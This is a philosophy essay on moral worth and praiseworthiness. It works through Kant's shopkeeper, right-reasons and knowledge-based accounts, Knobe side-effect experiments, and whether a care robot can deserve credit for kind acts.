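The shopkeeper in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. But a reputation for honesty is good for business, which is enough to explain his prices even if he cares nothing for honesty or his customers. Kant holds that the shopkeeper acts *in accordance with duty* but not *from duty*, and that his conduct therefore lacks *moral worth*. Philosophers use this term for the value a right act has when the agent deserves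 credit for its being right.

The shopkeeper's prices are fair, but he charges them only because honesty happens to be profitable. If he could safely overcharge children, the same motive would give him a reason to do it.

Bob is in a similar position with Alice. If Celia enjoyed seeing Alice embarrassed, his wish to please Celia would give him a reason to embarrass Alice. But the comparison is unfair to Bob in one respect, because the shopkeeper wants his own profit while Bob wants another person to be happy, which is a good thing to want. If Bob pleased Alice to win a bet, he would be much closer to the shopkeeper.

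Kant would find no moral worth in the kinder Bob's act either. He thinks that people who help others because they naturally enjoy spreading happiness deserve praise and encouragement, but that their conduct has no moral worth, because it comes from a feeling that only happens to lead them to do the right thing. If such a man lost all his sympathy through troubles of his own and still helped others out of duty, his help would have moral worth. By this standard, the kinder Bob would deserve more moral credit if he brought Alice flowers out of duty on a day when he didn't feel like it. That seems a strange thing to want from a friend, and many philosophers have looked for an account that gives more credit to people who act out of affection.

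### Acting for the reasons that make the act right

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two main positions on moral worth. One is that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is morally right, and the other is that the agent must do it because of the features that make it right. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold versions of the second position. Fearnley quotes Arpaly as holding that a praiseworthy agent does the right thing for "the reasons making it right". Markovits holds that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it.

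On this view, an agent doesn't need to think about morality to deserve credit. Someone who jumps into a pond because a child is drowning has acted for the reason that makes the rescue right, even if she never thought about duty.

Giving Alice flowers isn't a duty in the way that rescuing a drowning child is, but there are two obvious reasons to do it, Alice's happiness and Celia's. The kinder Bob acts for both reasons. The original Bob acts only for the second, which is a good reason, since Celia's happiness could justify the price of some tulips even if Alice were only mildly pleased. He therefore deserves credit for being kind to Celia but not for being kind to Alice, because he wasn't trying to make Alice happy for her own sake. Asking how much credit he deserves for the gift as a whole combines two questions that have different answers.

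The original Bob can truthfully say that he bought the flowers because they'll make Alice happy. That fact is one of his motivating reasons and also helps justify the gift, so the two kinds of reason seem to coincide after all. But if this were enough, the shopkeeper would qualify too, since he gives his customers a fair deal because doing so brings them back. To exclude him, a defender of the view can require that the fact move the agent in the same way that it justifies the act. Alice's happiness helps justify the gift because it is good for Alice, but it moves Bob because Celia will see it.

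If Celia simply loves to watch people give each other flowers, Alice's happiness is only a side effect. On the right-reasons view, a Bob who foresees Alice's happiness but doesn't care about it and the original Bob both get credit for Celia's happiness but not for Alice's.

Fearnley thinks the right-reasons view needs a further condition about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A condition of this kind is attractive in the shopkeeper's case, because people are bothered by how he would behave if cheating paid. In Bob's case, we could ask whether he would still do something nice for Alice in a week when Celia was away. If he wouldn't in one such week, that wouldn't prove much, because even a good friend can be busy. But if he never would, it would be hard to believe that he had ever brought Alice flowers for her own sake.

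### Knowing that the act is right

Paulina Sliwa takes the first position but also requires knowledge. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, she argues that an act has moral worth if and only if it is motivated by both the agent's concern for doing what is right and her knowledge that the act is right.

In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa supports this with an objection to the right-reasons view. People often ask for moral advice when they can't work out what to do, and someone who follows good advice may know that an act is right without understanding why. Sliwa argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the right-reasons view. Depending on what it means for a reason to make an act right, either people who seek and follow moral advice don't deserve praise, or some wrong acts by unsavoury characters have moral worth.

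None of the three Bobs, as described, meets her own condition, because their stories don't mention a concern for doing what is right. Suppose we add that the original Bob wondered whether it was acceptable to give Alice flowers for Celia's sake, correctly concluded that it was, and would have dropped the plan otherwise. His concern for what is right would then have affected his decision by removing an objection, much as the florist's profit did for the Bob who wouldn't buy from a shop that was losing money, but he would still have given the flowers to please Celia.

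*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* presents a counterexample to the knowledge requirement. Two people text a wise rabbi with moral questions. The rabbi answers one of them, but a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone answers the other and, by chance, gives the answer the rabbi would have given. Both people have good reason to trust the reply, and both believe the truth, but only the first knows that her act is right. It is hard to see why she should deserve more praise than the second for acting on the reply. The example is persuasive, but Sliwa's position could require justified true belief instead of knowledge and otherwise stay the same.

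For gifts between friends, the right-reasons view seems closer to what we value. Alice would probably rather have flowers from someone who wanted to please her than from someone who had correctly worked out that giving them was right. Sliwa's condition is more appealing when the right act is hard to identify and a kind person could easily get it wrong.

### Credit for a plan that worked

Neither theory gives the original Bob more credit than the indifferent Bob for Alice's happiness. Yet the original Bob found out which flowers she likes and was ready to try again if the first bunch failed, and the indifferent Bob did none of this to make her happy. The original Bob seems to deserve some extra credit for that.

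An agent deserves credit for a good it produced as a means, but the credit is for competence, which is different from moral worth. A chef who cooks only for his wages deserves praise for an excellent dinner, but not for generosity. Similarly, the original Bob deserves some praise for understanding Alice well enough to delight her, as he would if he had correctly guessed her favourite film.

| | Moved by Alice's happiness for her sake | Moved by concern for what is right | Planned Alice's happiness |
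|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as described | No | Not in the story as told | Yes |
| Bob who also has her happiness as a goal | Yes | Not in the story as told | Yes |
| Bob who foresees it and doesn't care | No | Not in the story as told | No |

A numerical measure of praise can easily confuse different kinds of credit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure requires the agent to have intended the outcome, so it rules out praising the indifferent Bob for Alice's happiness but allows praise for the original Bob. That is reasonable if praise is for carrying out a plan, but less so if it is for caring about Alice, since a confidence trickster also has to work out what makes his victims happy.

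People seem to consider skill when they decide what an agent did intentionally. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Cova's review of the experiments, describes a story in which Jake needs to hit a bull's-eye to win a rifle contest. When Jake was an expert with steady hands, 79 per cent of participants said he hit it intentionally. When his hand slipped and the bullet landed there anyway, only 28 per cent said so. In a second pair of stories, in which Jake shoots his aunt for her money, the figures were 95 and 76 per cent. Luck made much less difference when the act was a murder, which suggests that participants were judging more than Jake's control over the gun.

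### The chairman who doesn't care

The best-known evidence that moral opinion affects such judgments concerns side effects. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the company's chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. The second story is the same except that the program helps the environment.

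The chairman has the same goal in both stories and is equally indifferent to the side effect. But 82 per cent of readers of the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of readers of the second said he helped it intentionally.

To check that the effect was not specific to companies or pollution, Knobe gave another 42 people in the park a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. In one version, his order moves soldiers into the line of fire and some of them die; in the other, it moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. Of those who read the first version, 77 per cent said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30 per cent of those who read the second said he intentionally took them out of it.

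Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. This pattern is now called the *Knobe effect* or *side-effect effect*.

The indifferent Bob resembles the chairman in the helpful story, though on a smaller scale. Most of Knobe's participants would presumably say that Bob didn't make Alice happy intentionally, and would give him little praise for it. If he knew Alice was allergic to the flowers and gave them to her just as indifferently, they would presumably say that he made her ill intentionally.

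### A larger test, and where the effect fails

Knobe's samples were small and unrepresentative, drawn from people in a Manhattan park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population, assigning 1,152 to the harmful story and 1,143 to the helpful one. In the harmful story, 90.5 per cent said the chairman acted intentionally, against 7.5 per cent in the helpful one, a larger difference than in New York. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 meant none, blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44.

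They also compared people who gave the same answer about intention, which helps with Bob's case. Among those who thought that the chairman had acted intentionally, the average was 5.34 for blame and 3.90 for praise. Among those who thought he had not, it was 3.70 and 2.32. Believing that an effect was intentional therefore went with roughly a point and a half more blame or praise in both stories. But even among people who agreed about intention, blame exceeded praise by about 1.4 points, roughly half the overall gap. So people's opinions about intention can't be the whole reason why they blame more readily than they praise. (Only 86 people thought the chairman had intentionally helped, so the figure for their praise is the least certain of the four.)

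The effect was stronger among people in managerial positions and weaker among first-generation immigrants. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these differences as suggestions for further studies, since they looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Other researchers have found the effect in young children and in several languages, but it may not be universal. A 2017 study by Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat, whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'side-effect effect'*, covered 11 groups of adults from eight very different cultures. The original result generalized only to a limited extent, and it was reversed in two rural, traditional groups. So the German result, though strong evidence about Germany, can't settle what people elsewhere would think of the chairman.

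### When the good effect is a means

Unlike the chairman, who doesn't need the environment to improve, Bob needs Alice to be happy. In 2012, Florian Cova and Hichem Naar tested whether the asymmetry between good and bad side effects extends to means. It did in their first experiment, where people were more willing to call a means intentional when it was bad than when it was good. They found in their second and third experiments that people still generally consider means more intentional than side effects.

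The flower case has this structure. A nastier man might tread on Alice's foot because her yelp will make Celia laugh. Like Bob, he intends what he does to Alice as a means of pleasing Celia. If Cova and Naar's result carries over, people will be less likely to say that Bob made Alice happy intentionally than that the other man hurt her intentionally. They should still be more likely to say that the original Bob made her happy intentionally than that the indifferent one did, since only the original Bob uses her happiness as a means.

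The result is about what people call intentional, so we can't infer from it how much they would praise Bob. But it suggests that a judge who relied on whether "Bob intentionally made Alice happy" sounds right might not count her happiness among his means. The judge can avoid this mistake by asking what Bob's plan required.

Most research on how people morally judge means and side effects has concerned harm. Some studies had not found that people judge a harm caused as a means differently from the same harm caused as a side effect, especially when other factors such as personal contact were absent. Adam Feltz and Joshua May therefore combined the results of this research in a meta-analysis, *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (2017).

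### Why people judge help and harm differently

Some psychologists think the Knobe effect is a mistake. In their view, participants exaggerate how intentional the harm was because they are angry with the chairman and want to blame him. Cova objects that people whose brain damage has weakened their emotional reactions still show the effect. He adds that it also appears in a story where the program decreases or increases sales in New Jersey. Most people say that the chairperson intentionally decreased sales but did not intentionally increase them, even though they don't blame her for the decrease more than they praise her for the increase.

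A second group of researchers thinks the questionnaire is at fault. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let participants choose how to describe the harmful chairman's conduct. According to Cova, 86 per cent chose the description with "knowingly" and only 1 per cent the one with "intentionally". Perhaps people said "intentionally" in the earlier experiments only because a plain "no" seemed to excuse him.

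Cova then tried the same method on a story in which the chairman harms the environment as a means. Participants again rarely chose "intentionally". On most philosophical accounts, harm done as a means is intentional, so he concludes that either the method is unreliable or those accounts need drastic revision. The method seems more likely to be at fault, since a person who picks "knowingly" as the best description need not think that "intentionally" is false.

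Knobe at first explained the effect by pointing out that we blame people for harm they merely foresee, but praise them for a benefit only if they were trying to produce it. If the concept of intentional action exists to help us praise and blame, it will follow the same rule. *Explaining the Knobe effect* also defends people's verdicts on praise and blame, but treats what they say about intention as a mistake. It argues that the asymmetry arises only if we put praise and blame under a single concept of moral responsibility.

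Knobe's rule fits the indifferent Bob, who wasn't trying to please Alice and gets no praise for pleasing her. It has more trouble when the effect is a means. The original Bob is trying to make Alice happy and the man who treads on her foot is trying to hurt her, so by this rule both act intentionally and there should be no asymmetry between them, but Cova and Naar found one. The rule also fails for a woman who has to fill in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation and deeply regrets that this will make the local children sad. She foresees the bad effect, but most people say she didn't make the children sad intentionally.

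Dean Pettit and Knobe later proposed that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect of him. A drink at 20 degrees is cold for coffee but not for beer, because we expect coffee to be hot. We expect a decent chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment and keen to help it, so his indifference looks like being in favour of the harm but uninterested in the help. This explains the case of the woman with the pond, whose regret is what we would expect. It could also explain judgments about means, since we expect a man who brings flowers to want the recipient to be happy for her own sake, and the original Bob falls short of that. *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* tested this explanation against three others in six experiments, and shifts in default attitudes explained people's judgments best.

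Even this account needs amending, because the expectations don't always match participants' own morals. In another of Knobe's stories, a businessman in Nazi Germany who cares only about profit makes changes that violate a racial identification law. Of the participants who read this version, 81 per cent said he violated the law intentionally. When the changes fulfilled the law's requirements instead, 30 per cent said he fulfilled them intentionally. Participants presumably thought it better to violate the law. Cova suggests that the relevant expectations can come from laws and habits as well as from morality, and that the most prominent one determines the judgment.

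He also thinks that the word "intentionally" has several meanings. If we expect someone to favour an effect, we take the question of whether he brought it about intentionally to mean whether he acted out of a desire for it. If we expect him to oppose the effect, we take the question to mean whether he acted without being forced. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) reports four experiments that support a related idea, that people interpret questions about intentionally helping and intentionally harming in fundamentally different ways.

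If that is right, people may understand what the chairman or Bob wants and disagree only about what to call it. Cova compares a story in which ten children are in a burning school and five survive. Most people say that many children died but deny that many survived, even though they know that both numbers are five. But the debate continues. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three experiments on the similar asymmetry in what people say an agent *knew*. The experiments were designed to reduce errors, for instance by showing participants the harmful and helpful stories together, and the paper uses them to challenge the view that the asymmetry is a mistake.

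None of these explanations makes it wrong to praise Bob less than we would blame the man who treads on Alice's foot. Kind acts and cruel ones may call for different standards. But the same standard should apply to the original Bob and the kinder Bob, since both do something good. The difference in credit between them comes from what each wanted for Alice.

### Whether a robot can deserve credit

Suppose a care robot brings Alice flowers because Celia is visiting and will enjoy seeing Alice pleased. Does the robot deserve any credit, or does all the credit belong to the people who built and use it?

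There is a case for crediting the robot. On the right-reasons view, credit depends on how an agent's reasons relate to the reasons that justify its act, and the definition does not require the agent to be biological. If the robot brought Alice flowers when Celia was away, stopped when they no longer cheered her up, and let its other tasks suffer somewhat to find something better, it would pass the tests that distinguish the kinder Bob from the original one. Anyone who praises the kinder Bob for this conduct needs to explain why the robot deserves no credit for the same conduct.

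The usual answer is that the robot doesn't care about Alice in the sense that matters. An as-if goal is a weak basis for saying that a machine deserves something. Deserved praise also seems to be good for the person who receives it, but it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for a robot. Sliwa's condition is harder still for a machine to meet, because it requires a concern for what is right. A language model can produce the sentence "I did it because it was right", but that doesn't show that it has this concern, since the shopkeeper could say the same.

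Praising a robot to encourage more of the same, even if it doesn't deserve the praise, seems to confuse praise with training. In the CoinRun experiments, the reward for collecting coins shaped the player's behaviour, but it wasn't a reward for wanting coins.

If the robot gets no credit, we can ask the same questions about the people behind it. A company might want residents to be happy only so that their families renew the contract. It would be in the original Bob's position, or a worse one, since its end is profit. A designer who took the job because she wanted lonely people to have better days would resemble the kinder Bob. A nurse who sends the robot to Alice's room because Alice has had a bad week acts for Alice's sake more directly than the designer, who may never have heard of her. The nurse deserves most of the credit for these flowers, and the designer deserves credit for making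 them possible. Giving credit to one doesn't reduce what the other deserves.

The case against giving people all the credit is that sometimes none of them planned the good result. The robot might discover that Alice likes hearing the flowers' Latin names, which nobody had thought of. Its designers deserve praise for building something likely to make such discoveries, but not for thinking of this one. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes a harm that no person could have foreseen or controlled. A gap in credit is less troubling, because Alice can enjoy the Latin names without knowing whom to thank, whereas a victim may need someone to answer for a harm.

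For now, it seems better to give moral credit to people and to praise a robot as we might praise a well-made tool. That could change if there were good evidence that a machine cared about someone, rather than just behaving as if it did. Changing the robot's goal set does not settle who deserves credit. An engineer who adds Alice's happiness to the list only so that the product will pass an ethics test has the same kind of reason as the shopkeeper, even if the change leads the robot to treat Alice better.
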